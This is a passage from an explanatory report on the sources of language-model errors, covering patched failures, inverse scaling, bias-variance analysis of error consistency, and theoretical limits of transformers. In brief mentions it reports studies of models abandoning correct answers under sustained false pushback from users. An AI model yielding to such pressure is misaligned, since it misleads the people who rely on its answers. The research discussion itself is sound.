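A tester needs the older model to check that the fresh questions are no harder than the famous one. New material can be harder for reasons unrelated to any patch. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models cope with newer text and events and found that performance declined over time. For letter counting, a tester can avoid this problem by inventing words, which do not depend on recent knowledge.

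The fresh questions should also differ from the original by varying amounts. Counting the letter "n" in an invented word is a close variant. Finding the fourth letter from the end is more distant, though it depends on the same access to spelling. For the supposed weakness Sotala describes, another sliding puzzle would be a close variant, and keeping track of objects in a long story would be a distant one. Success on only the close variants would suggest that a model had learned a procedure for one type of task. Sotala's argument would be much weaker if models also passed the distant ones without a hint about which method to use.

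Each question also needs to be tested in several wordings. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT over time, and their results prompted a debate about whether it was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that its capability had declined, but its behaviour had changed, so people needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability. A newer model could likewise seem more capable merely because it suits an old prompt better.

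Tracking failures that never became famous would be another way to check whether repairs come from general improvement or from patching. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) names two patterns behind frequent errors, "first event bias" and "rounding up primes", that have attracted far less attention than the strawberry question. General improvement is the better explanation if obscure failures disappear as quickly as famous ones, and patching is the better explanation if only the famous ones disappear.

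Nobody has yet run this full comparison, but some existing results come close to parts of it. Dekoninck and colleagues drew their refuted statements from recent research so that they would be new, and GPT-6.1 Sol's lack of failures on the August 2026 set looks like a repair that generalized. The results from nine models on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles suggest the opposite, although those models had extended reasoning switched off.

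An obvious further test of whether models abandon correct answers is to argue with them for longer. A study Kelley reports put seven models under sustained pressure from false claims and found weaknesses that a single exchange could miss. The models were old, so the result leaves open whether newer ones, which now withstand a simple objection, would also withstand an hour of persistence. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found that the wording of the pressure mattered too.

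### What the record supports about bugs

Of the failures reviewed here, letter counting and the reversal curse best support the bug explanation, because researchers have identified the cause of each and shown that changing it helps. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, argues that a problem shared by every model tested may be generic rather than a quirk of one model. That is a good reason to take such a problem seriously, but these two failures show that a generic problem can still be a bug if all developers use the same kind of tokenizer or the same training objective.

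For many of the other expired findings, the record shows that the error went away but not why. Better arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, for instance, would be expected if a capability limit receded as models improved. A specific adjustment seems more likely for the finding that expired in six weeks, since general ability rarely changes so much in that time. Even then, the developers may have made the adjustment before the paper came out.

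Choosing famous failures probably makes repair look more common than it is. Developers have a reason to fix a failure once it is famous, and the correct answers end up in later training data. Famous failures also tend to be easy to demonstrate and score, which makes them easier to train away than a vague decline in prose quality. And a list of failures found between 2022 and 2025 cannot include errors that first appeared in 2026 models, so every failure on it could be repaired while models kept making new kinds of mistakes.

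Reported failures can also appear to shrink for a statistical reason. Striking results attract citations, and some are striking partly by luck. If a small study reported an effect of 50 percentage points when the true figure was 30, a perfect replication on the same model would find only 60% of the published effect, even though nobody had repaired anything.

Some biases run the other way. The Stanford panel includes small models, which may keep errors that the strongest models have lost, and the original test set-ups may not suit models that reason at length. Users' complaints also suggest that a weakness can return in a new form. People quoted by The AI Downside complained that coding models ignored written rules in their project files, which resembles Sotala's trouble with the instruction to ask one question at a time. Queen and Zou found that failures with instructions over several turns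 had weakened but not disappeared.

There are too few findings to show that bugs and limits go away while inherited habits of judgement stay. Three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or grew stronger, compared with eight of the other forty. One finding more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

Even if repaired and lasting failures divided clearly by origin, ease of scoring could also explain the division. Developers can automatically score letter counts and arithmetic, which have correct answers, but mostly can't do the same for matters of taste, so the first group may improve faster whatever the origin of the errors. Random numbers don't fit this explanation well, because anyone can measure whether a model picks the numbers from 1 to 10 equally often, yet the unevenness has grown. Perhaps few developers have tried to correct it, since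 a user who asks for one random number can't tell that the model favours some numbers.

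## What happens to errors as models grow and reason longer?

Queen and Zou's trends follow release dates, so they do not isolate the effect of size or of longer reasoning. Researchers study the effect of size on errors by comparing larger and smaller models from the same family, and the effect of reasoning by varying how long a single model reasons about a question.

### What scaling laws predict

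Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will predict text. They measure this with a number called the *loss*. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% adds about 0.7 and a probability of 5% adds about 3.0. The loss of the whole model is the average over a large body of text. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, summarize how it depends on the model's size:

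loss ∝ N^(−α)

Here N is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and α is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a loss about 21% lower. Similar laws describe the effects of increasing training data and computing power.

A model's average loss can fall while particular errors get worse. Suppose a larger model lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 on 999 of every 1,000 tokens but raises it from 2.0 to 4.0 on the remaining one. The average still drops to about 1.9. The loss also measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If 70% of the people who begin a certain sentence end it with a popular misconception, a perfect predictor would give that misconception a probability of 70%. Post-training also changes a model's behavior in ways that scaling laws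 for text prediction do not cover.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2023 McKenzie and colleagues published the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the causes the organizers identified. Larger models sometimes relied too heavily on what they had learned in training, imitated undesirable patterns in the training text, or solved an easier task that resembled the intended one.

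A task called hindsight neglect illustrates the last of these. Models had to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose the bet carries a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. It loses $88 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the person happens to win. Before the question, the prompt gave ten solved examples in which every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost. A model could therefore match the examples by judging a bet either by its average payoff or by its result. The final question described a bad bet that won or a good bet that lost, so the two rules gave different answers.

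A very small model finds neither rule and guesses, so it gets about half the questions right. A somewhat larger model picks up the simpler rule from the examples and scores well below half. A still larger model works out the average payoff and answers correctly. This account is an interpretation, but it fits later results. Wei and colleagues tested a wider range of models in 2023, and Saxena and colleagues report that on many of the tasks, scores that had fallen as models grew rose again at larger sizes. A solved example or an instruction to reason step by step also reduced some of the failures. OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-4 had reversed the downward trend on hindsight neglect.

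The fact that an error worsens as models grow is therefore weaker evidence against a capability limit than it first appears. Over a narrow range of sizes, a model can become able to find a shortcut before it can identify why the shortcut is wrong. People also often judge decisions by how they turned out, but the misleading examples in the prompt are enough to explain the model's mistake.

### Do larger models write too much?

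Contestants designed tasks for the Prize to expose weaknesses, but Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for inverse scaling in standard benchmarks. He tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models with 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

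Hakim argues that larger models introduce mistakes by elaborating too much. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three smaller and four larger models under three prompts.

| Prompt | Smaller models correct | Larger models correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer requested | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Final answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

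Asking for brevity removed two thirds of the smaller models' lead over the larger ones, and reversed it on two of the five benchmarks. In school mathematics, the smaller models went from 13.1 points ahead to 7.7 behind, and in science and technology from 27.3 ahead to 15.9 behind. The request made almost no difference on reading comprehension, perhaps because those questions require a model to combine several sentences of a passage.

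If a one-line instruction corrects an error, the model could already answer, so the error was not a capability limit. It could be a bug in the prompt or the grading, or a feature inherited from humans. Hakim suggests that human raters taught larger models to be wordy by rewarding thoroughness, but the experiment did not test this.

The grading may be unreliable because the brief prompt changed more than the length. The usual multiple-choice prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one also told the model to reply with a letter. Hakim's grading program searched each response for an answer and marked it wrong if it found none, and responses could not exceed 512 tokens. Some of the larger models' errors may therefore have been correct answers in an unexpected form. In a manual check of 200 responses, the program had read 98.5% correctly, but any failures would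 probably be concentrated among the 115 problems where larger models seemed to do badly.

Chance probably contributed too, because Hakim selected those problems after larger models had failed them under one particular prompt, and almost any other prompt would have brought some of the scores back up. The experiment did not include a reworded prompt that allowed long answers, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from this effect. The size groups are also less reliable than they appear. The appendix refers to 11 models of at least 70 billion parameters but lists only four, and two of the four "larger" models in the second experiment have 32 billion and 67 billion. The result is good evidence that some inverse scaling comes from prompts and grading, but brevity probably does not account for all of the 26-point improvement.

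### When larger models misread pictures

Saxena and colleagues ran a bigger comparison of models that answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions, grouped by type. For each type of question and each pair of models in a family, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted the number that only the larger model got right. They called a difference of 5 or more inverse scaling if there were at least 20 questions of that type.

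By this rule, inverse scaling occurred in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), while the larger model led by the same margin in 47.9%. Inverse scaling was rarer between the smallest and largest models of a family, occurring in 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%). Most of the curves rose and fell several times instead of declining steadily.

Some exceptions were large, however. On a puzzle that involves choosing the piece that completes a picture, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 32 billion scored 62%. Larger models did worse on thirteen types of question in at least three of the four families, so a single badly trained model cannot explain the pattern.

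The original prompts asked for a direct answer, although some models wrote out their reasoning anyway. Saxena and colleagues therefore repeated all 375 cases, this time asking both models to think step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from 8 questions to zero. It still led by at least 5 questions in 96 cases, while the larger model now led by at least 5 in 101. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost. But step-by-step reasoning also made the smaller model less accurate in 251 cases, which accounts for part of the narrowing.

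Some cases would have disappeared in any retest, because a lead of 5 questions can easily arise by chance. When the team re-ran six of the strongest cases with identical prompts on different hardware, the lead changed by as many as 11 questions. But chance doesn't explain all of the original 375 cases, because 26% of them met the threshold again. If they had all been noise, only about 4% should have done so, which is roughly the rate among all comparisons.

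Whether a case persisted depended on what the question required. On two benchmarks that mostly test perception, 49% and 42% of the cases persisted, compared with only 8% on the main set of university-level questions. Where writing out steps restored the right answer, the larger model probably had the necessary knowledge but too little computation to apply it when it had to answer at once. That is a capability limit, and it disappears with more computation per answer.

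Extra reasoning steps cannot supply a detail that the model never extracted from the image. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. The study used GPT-5.5 to sort 8,230 responses by type of error. Perception failures and knowledge gaps usually appeared early, in chains of reasoning about as long as those that led to correct answers. Reasoning failures appeared late, in much longer chains. The paper conjectures that more reasoning would not fix failures of perception or gaps in knowledge.

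None of this explains why a larger model should perceive images less accurately than a smaller one. In 271 of the 375 cases, the two models had the same class of vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers. A shared encoder could explain why the larger model did no better, but not why it did worse. Models in one family can also differ in training data and post-training, and a defect in either would be a bug that happened to affect the larger model. Saxena and colleagues propose training models of several sizes with one fully published recipe, which would show whether size itself does harm.

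### Does longer reasoning reduce errors?

Letting a model reason for longer generally improves its answers, but not always. In 2025 Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. *HyperLogic* (2026) compared seven newer models on difficult logic problems in Chinese. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did best, with 77.6% and 74.2% correct. The models' median chains of reasoning ranged from about 15,000 to 53,000 tokens, and longer chains did not consistently go with higher accuracy. On problems that nearly all the models solved, two models typically used more than 27,000 tokens, while the others used between 5,600 and 12,500. These two kept rechecking their calculations and reaching the same answers.

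Such comparisons are weak evidence of how extra reasoning affects a particular error, because the models differ in many other ways and tend to reason longer about harder questions. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether a model that is wrong half the time fails the same questions on every attempt or different ones each time, which matters for identifying the cause of its errors.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

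Hägele and colleagues separate these two possibilities with a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

*Bias* measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one. It covers any consistent deviation, so it is much broader than cognitive bias. *Variance* measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average. Researchers estimate both by asking the same question many times. They then add up the results over all the questions and calculate the fraction of the error that comes from scatter:

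Error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while a value of 1 means its average answer is correct and all of its error comes from inconsistency.

If a question has four options and A is correct, we write the correct answer as (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always chooses B has the average answer (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared differences are 1 for A and 1 for B, so bias² is 2. The answers never vary, so the variance is 0. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses a different measure of distance for its main results, based on the logarithms of probabilities, but squared error is easier to follow and gave similar results.

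A model that chooses at random among four options gives an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Its bias² is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)², or 0.75. Each individual answer, such as (0, 0, 1, 0), is the same squared distance from that average, so the variance is also 0.75 and error-incoherence is 0.5. The table also includes two models that are right 60% of the time.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two wrong answers match |
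|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 33% |
| A 60% of the time, otherwise B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 100% |
| A 60% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 33% |

The model that alternates between A and B has a fairly high error-incoherence even though its wrong answer is always the same, because the measure counts switching between right and wrong answers as inconsistency.

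Error-incoherence also tends to rise as mistakes become rarer. If a model chooses wrong option B with probability p and is otherwise right, bias² is 2p² and variance is 2p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p. It is 0.5 when the model errs half the time and 0.9 when it errs one time in ten. Over a whole test, error-incoherence depends on how the mistakes are spread across questions. A model that scores 90% because it always gives the same wrong answers to a tenth of the questions has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that scores 90% because it chooses one particular wrong option on a tenth of its attempts at each question has an error-incoherence of 0.9.

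### Easy questions, hard questions and long answers

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, asking most questions at least 30 times. The tasks included graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations.

One study of model size sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate at every level. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the errors stayed about as consistent or became less so, though that trend was noisy.

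The result for easy questions is more informative because fewer errors would tend to push error-incoherence up, as the arithmetic above shows. A fall therefore means that the remaining errors were concentrated on questions the model repeatedly got wrong. These errors could reflect persistent misconceptions or faults in the test. The calculation assumes that every official answer is correct, so a model that keeps giving the right answer to a question whose official answer is wrong would appear consistently mistaken.

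In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they apparently learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

The clearest pattern was that error-incoherence, or a similar measure of scatter, was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. This held for every model and type of task. Qwen3 models of different sizes showed almost the same scatter at a given length of reasoning. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably less consistent.

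This comparison controls for question difficulty, but it does not show that length causes inconsistency. A model may write more once it is confused. Some questions may also allow plausible short arguments for only one or two options but plausible long arguments for all of them. When Hägele and colleagues requested more reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Developers who raise the reasoning budget should therefore not expect more erratic errors.

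Critics objected to the word "incoherence" and to the paper's conclusions about AI risk. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model would be almost perfect, yet nearly all of its error would count as incoherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the measure describes what the remaining failures look like, not how many there are. Another reply on the authors' behalf accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

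### Why repeated attempts correct only some errors

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the random guesser in the table, averaging ten answers at a time would cut variance from 0.75 to 0.075, but bias² would stay at 0.75 because the average would still give the correct option only a quarter of the weight.

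People often take a majority vote instead of an average. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, give a condition for when this works. Let p be the model's accuracy on a question and κ the share of its wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. With enough votes, the right answer wins if p − κ(1 − p) is positive. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If its errors spread evenly over three wrong options, the result is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and more votes make the right answer more likely to win. If all its errors fall on one option, the result is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

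Taking a majority vote among a model's answers to the same question can help diagnose an error. If voting removes the error, the model already tended towards the right answer but was unreliable. If the error persists however many answers are counted, something pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer.

### Newer tests find more repeated mistakes

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, so the models they studied are several generations old. Later studies measure consistency differently and seem at first to contradict the finding about longer reasoning.

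Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that Qwen3 models' wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was switched on. Testing the same models with reasoning on and off kept the parameters and training identical, which is not possible when comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones. The chance that two wrong answers matched rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. This restriction matters because reasoning also made the model right more often, which left a different and presumably harder set of errors.

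Shen and Yao likewise found that wrong answers often converge on a single option, more so in larger models and in models built for reasoning. They also asked models to answer immediately and then again after reasoning in full. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's first answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 26% of the time on a ten-option knowledge test and 62% of the time on questions about short stories, which had fewer answer options.

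The apparent conflict with Hägele and colleagues comes largely from what each study measures. Althoubi looked only at wrong answers, while error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong. The model in the table that answers A 60% of the time and otherwise B is therefore inconsistent by error-incoherence, but perfectly consistent by Althoubi's measure because its wrong answers are all the same. Reasoning could make a model's few remaining mistakes more alike while leaving it uncertain whether a given attempt will succeed. Althoubi also switched reasoning on or off, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer chains with shorter ones.

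The Qwen3 models also date from 2025, so neither study shows how the newest systems behave. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, includes the more recent GPT-5.5. It used two sets of documents for each question to check whether a model that failed with the first set also failed with the second. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to fail with the second set when it had failed with the first as when it had answered correctly. Across the models, this figure ranged from 3.0 to 10.7. The paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs and few from random variation.

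The figures don't establish that conclusion, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error on four fifths of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest, and that every attempt is independent. An error on the first version of a question would then make an error on the second about seven times as likely as a correct first answer would, even though the model held no false beliefs. To distinguish false beliefs from random errors on hard questions, a tester would have to ask each question many times and record which wrong answers came up.

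### What consistency reveals about the cause

A model may give the same false answer every time because of a bug, such as a wrong entry in its training data, or because it inherited a popular misconception from people. A capability limit can also cause consistent errors, if the model lacks a fact and always makes the same plausible guess. Consistency therefore only slightly narrows down the cause, and researchers still need to try fixing the error or trace it to a stage of training.

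Inconsistent errors are more revealing because they don't fit a fixed false belief or a stable humanlike fallacy, either of which should push every attempt in the same direction. They fit a capability limit much better, particularly when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its slips, it will complete 10 steps without error in 90% of attempts but 50 steps in only 61%. The slips will also fall in different places and lead to different wrong answers. Some bugs, such as a tool connection that drops at random, also produce scattered failures, so a tester should rule those out first.

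Errors can also be partly consistent. A model that commits a well-known fallacy in 40% of its attempts and reasons correctly in the rest would have an error-incoherence of 0.6, even though all its mistakes would be the same fallacy. The split between bias and variance does not show what kind of mistakes a model makes, so testing whether stronger models make more humanlike mistakes requires examining the content of their wrong answers.

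## Which errors come from limits on what models can compute or learn?

A network may have too few layers to work out an answer before it has to start writing. Its training text may contain too few examples of what a task requires. Or, because it was trained to predict likely text, it may give a likely answer instead of a correct but unusual one. These capability limits call for different remedies. Much of the evidence comes from older models, so it is a better guide to how such limits work than to which errors remain.

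### What a network can compute in one pass

To choose its next token, a model passes the text through the same number of layers whether the question is hard or easy. Each layer contains *attention heads*, components that let a token gather a weighted average of information from other tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare this design, the *transformer*, to a circuit that can do many operations at once but only a limited number one after another.

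Some questions have to be answered in steps. Suppose a prompt lists people's mothers (John's is Helen, Charlotte's is Eve), then lists professions (Helen is a doctor, Jane is a teacher), and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The model has to identify John's mother as Helen before it can look up her profession. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably once the lists are long enough.

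The proof uses a game with three players. Grace knows all the mothers, Faye knows all the professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye can send Xavier a message but cannot talk to Grace, so she does not know that only Helen's profession matters. To be sure Xavier can answer, she has to send her whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits for n people and n possible professions.

An attention head gives Faye much less room than this, because it squeezes everything she knows into one weighted average. With H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, she can send only H(d + 1)p bits, where the extra 1 is a number that scales the average. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong whenever

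n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

For example, a layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 12,480 bits. A list of 1,000 people needs about 10,000 bits, so the theorem does not apply. A list of 2,000 needs about 22,000 bits, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 14%, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this proof fails for models with more than one layer, and modern models have dozens. With two layers, the lower one can bring Helen's name to the question, and the upper one can look up her profession. For deeper models, the researchers offer a different theorem, which depends on an unproven but widely accepted conjecture about computer memory and applies only to problems above some unknown size.

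Peng and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, later did without the conjecture. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), they proved that a model with L layers cannot carry out a certain kind of L-step composition if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

For a model with two layers and an Hdp of 10,000, the condition requires n, the size of the problem, to be at least 10,000^256, a number with more than a thousand digits. The theorem shows how the design must behave as problems grow without limit, but it cannot explain a chatbot's mistake about somebody's family tree.

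### Why models failed at long multiplication

Experiments gave a more practical reason to suspect a limit. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on tasks that combine many simple steps, including multiplication and a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (January 2025), its accuracy fell to 4% with four-digit numbers. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five.

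More training helped GPT-3 only with problems of the sizes it had practiced. The team trained it on about 1.8 million multiplications, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems. It solved new problems of those sizes almost perfectly, but got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems right. Training on worked solutions did not help it with larger problems either. Even among its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, an unfamiliar size, 82.3% had at least one error in the written steps. The model had apparently learned to match familiar patterns without learning a method that works for numbers of any length.

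Peng and colleagues think their theorems largely explain these failures. But Dziri and colleagues point out that transformers can in principle express solutions to every task they tested. Multiplication is an easy special case of the general problem that Peng and colleagues showed to be hard. No theorem about the architecture ruled out success, so the models failed because of what they had learned and how reliably they carried it out.

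Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that long chains of steps should fail. Suppose a model has a probability ε of slipping at each correct step and, once it has gone wrong, a probability of at most c of getting back on track at the next step. As the chain grows, the chance of a correct result approaches a value no higher than

c ÷ (c + ε)

If recovery is much rarer than slips, this is close to zero, and Dziri and colleagues considered that a reasonable assumption for their tasks. But the same formula permits 90% accuracy if the model slips on 1% of steps and has a 9% chance of recovering at each step after a slip. A model that checks its work has a much better chance of recovering than one that doesn't. Whether accuracy collapses over long reasoning therefore depends on how well a model finds its own mistakes, which the models of 2023 did poorly.

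### What written steps and tools change

The composition theorem for a single layer assumes that the model answers at once. If the model can first write "John's mother is Helen", only one lookup remains, because Helen's name is now in the text. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the class of problems known as P, which includes most of what ordinary programs can solve in a reasonable time. If the number of steps grows only in proportion to the length, they cannot solve all of these problems. What a transformer can compute therefore depends on the number of steps it can write as well as the size of the network.

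This proof is about what a transformer could do with ideal parameters. Haotian Ye, who worked on a similar proof, cautioned in the Quanta Magazine article that real models may not learn to solve such problems even with written steps. GPT-3, for example, failed on larger multiplications after training on worked solutions. Tools avoid this difficulty, because a model that can run code only needs to write a short multiplication program and copy the result.

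Researchers can measure the limit of what a model computes in a single pass by not letting it write out intermediate steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used this method on models trained on invented facts, so that no model could have memorized the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts but sometimes combined an invented fact with a real one.

Newer models do better with facts they already know. Around the start of 2026, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (radon, because he died at 86).

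| Model | Two linked facts | Three linked facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% correct | 3.9% correct |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% correct | 7% correct |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% correct | 34% correct |

With four linked facts, every model scored at or near chance. Greenblatt warns of a small possibility that Gemini sometimes used hidden reasoning, which would make its scores too high.

To get the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two-fact questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. This is strong evidence of a capability limit, because extra computation was enough to reduce the errors. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two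 and three facts perfectly. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be recalling one fact in time to use it to recall the next.

### What a limited amount of text can teach

More computation does not help if a model has learned the wrong rule. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a child hears than to the amount used to train commercial models. They saved copies of the model during training and tested each on 67 categories of English grammar. Each category had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the test was which sentence the model gave a higher probability.

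In 34 categories the model preferred the grammatical sentences from early on and kept doing so. In nine it started with the wrong preference and later corrected it. In the other 24 it also started with the wrong preference, and it had corrected only one by the end of training. It never went from a right preference to a wrong one.

Manna and colleagues think that misleading word pairs cause many of the persistent errors. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, but "Patrick is about to talk to" is incomplete. In a large collection of American English, however, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that relies mainly on neighbouring words will favour the incomplete sentence. They suggest that a network first learns which words are common, then which pairs are common, and only later longer patterns. If those pairs are misleading, it may learn a wrong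 preference that later training is too weak to reverse.

This explanation fitted 42 of the 44 categories that the researchers considered fair tests. However, they judged the fit by inspection after learning which categories the model had got wrong, and they had not yet built the simple word-pair model that would test the idea properly. They also found faults in the grammar test. One pair contrasts "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to", and the second has an unfair advantage because "gone to" is very common.

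People seldom write sentences like "Patrick is about to talk to", so the model did not copy these errors from them. It generalized poorly from good text, so the errors come from a limit on learning. This limit is not inherent to transformers, because GPT-2, a transformer with far more training, did much better on the same test.

The word "stuck" may be too strong, though. Developers usually increase the size of a model's adjustments gradually during a warm-up phase at the start of training. The listed settings give a warm-up of 32,000 steps, but the run lasted only 30,800, so the adjustments never reached full size. A longer run might have corrected more of the errors.

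### When the likely answer is the wrong one

A model that has learned a task can still do it less accurately when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, so the content should not affect accuracy. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

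How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three that appear most often in web text, and below 3% on all the others. A shift of 13, for example, is often used online to hide puzzle answers and spoilers. When GPT-4 failed, it often produced well-known text instead. For one message with a shift of 10, it wrote the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

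McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The middle term measures how well an answer fits the cipher, and the last term measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the last term would make no difference, but a real model gives some wrong answers a fit above zero. In one test, the correct answer said that names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". If the model had scored "chanted" as fitting the cipher 100 times better, but "changed" as 1,000 times more likely in such a sentence, it would have favored "changed" by ten to one.

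This preference for likely text is very useful when the evidence is noisy, such as when a user makes a typo. It causes errors when the task has one exact answer that the model cannot compute reliably. Better computation should therefore reduce the errors even if the preference remains. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for models, not that models cannot produce them.

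A later test fits this account well. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tasks to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Its error rate was much lower than GPT-4's, but its errors were more concentrated on improbable answers. If the least and most probable groups were the same size, the least probable answers would account for 87% of o1-preview's errors, compared with 64% of GPT-4's.

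How common a task was affected o1-preview's performance much less, at least on the original tests. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, although the rarer second-letter task took far more reasoning tokens. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", the model did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. The extra reasoning apparently hid the effect on the easier tests but did not remove it.

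No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on the reasoning models of 2026. These models may well decode most shift ciphers, particularly if they can run code, so a good test would need tasks hard enough to produce errors. It would also need to record both accuracy and how long the models reasoned.

### Do impossibility theorems explain errors?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) collect several proofs in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and conclude that hallucination, the confident assertion of something false, is inevitable in any model. The proofs are about errors of any kind, not hallucination specifically, and each depends on an assumption that matters a great deal in practice.

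The broadest argument numbers every possible model and every possible question, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. But the correct answers in this proof depend on the models' answers, and real facts, such as a person's date of birth, do not.

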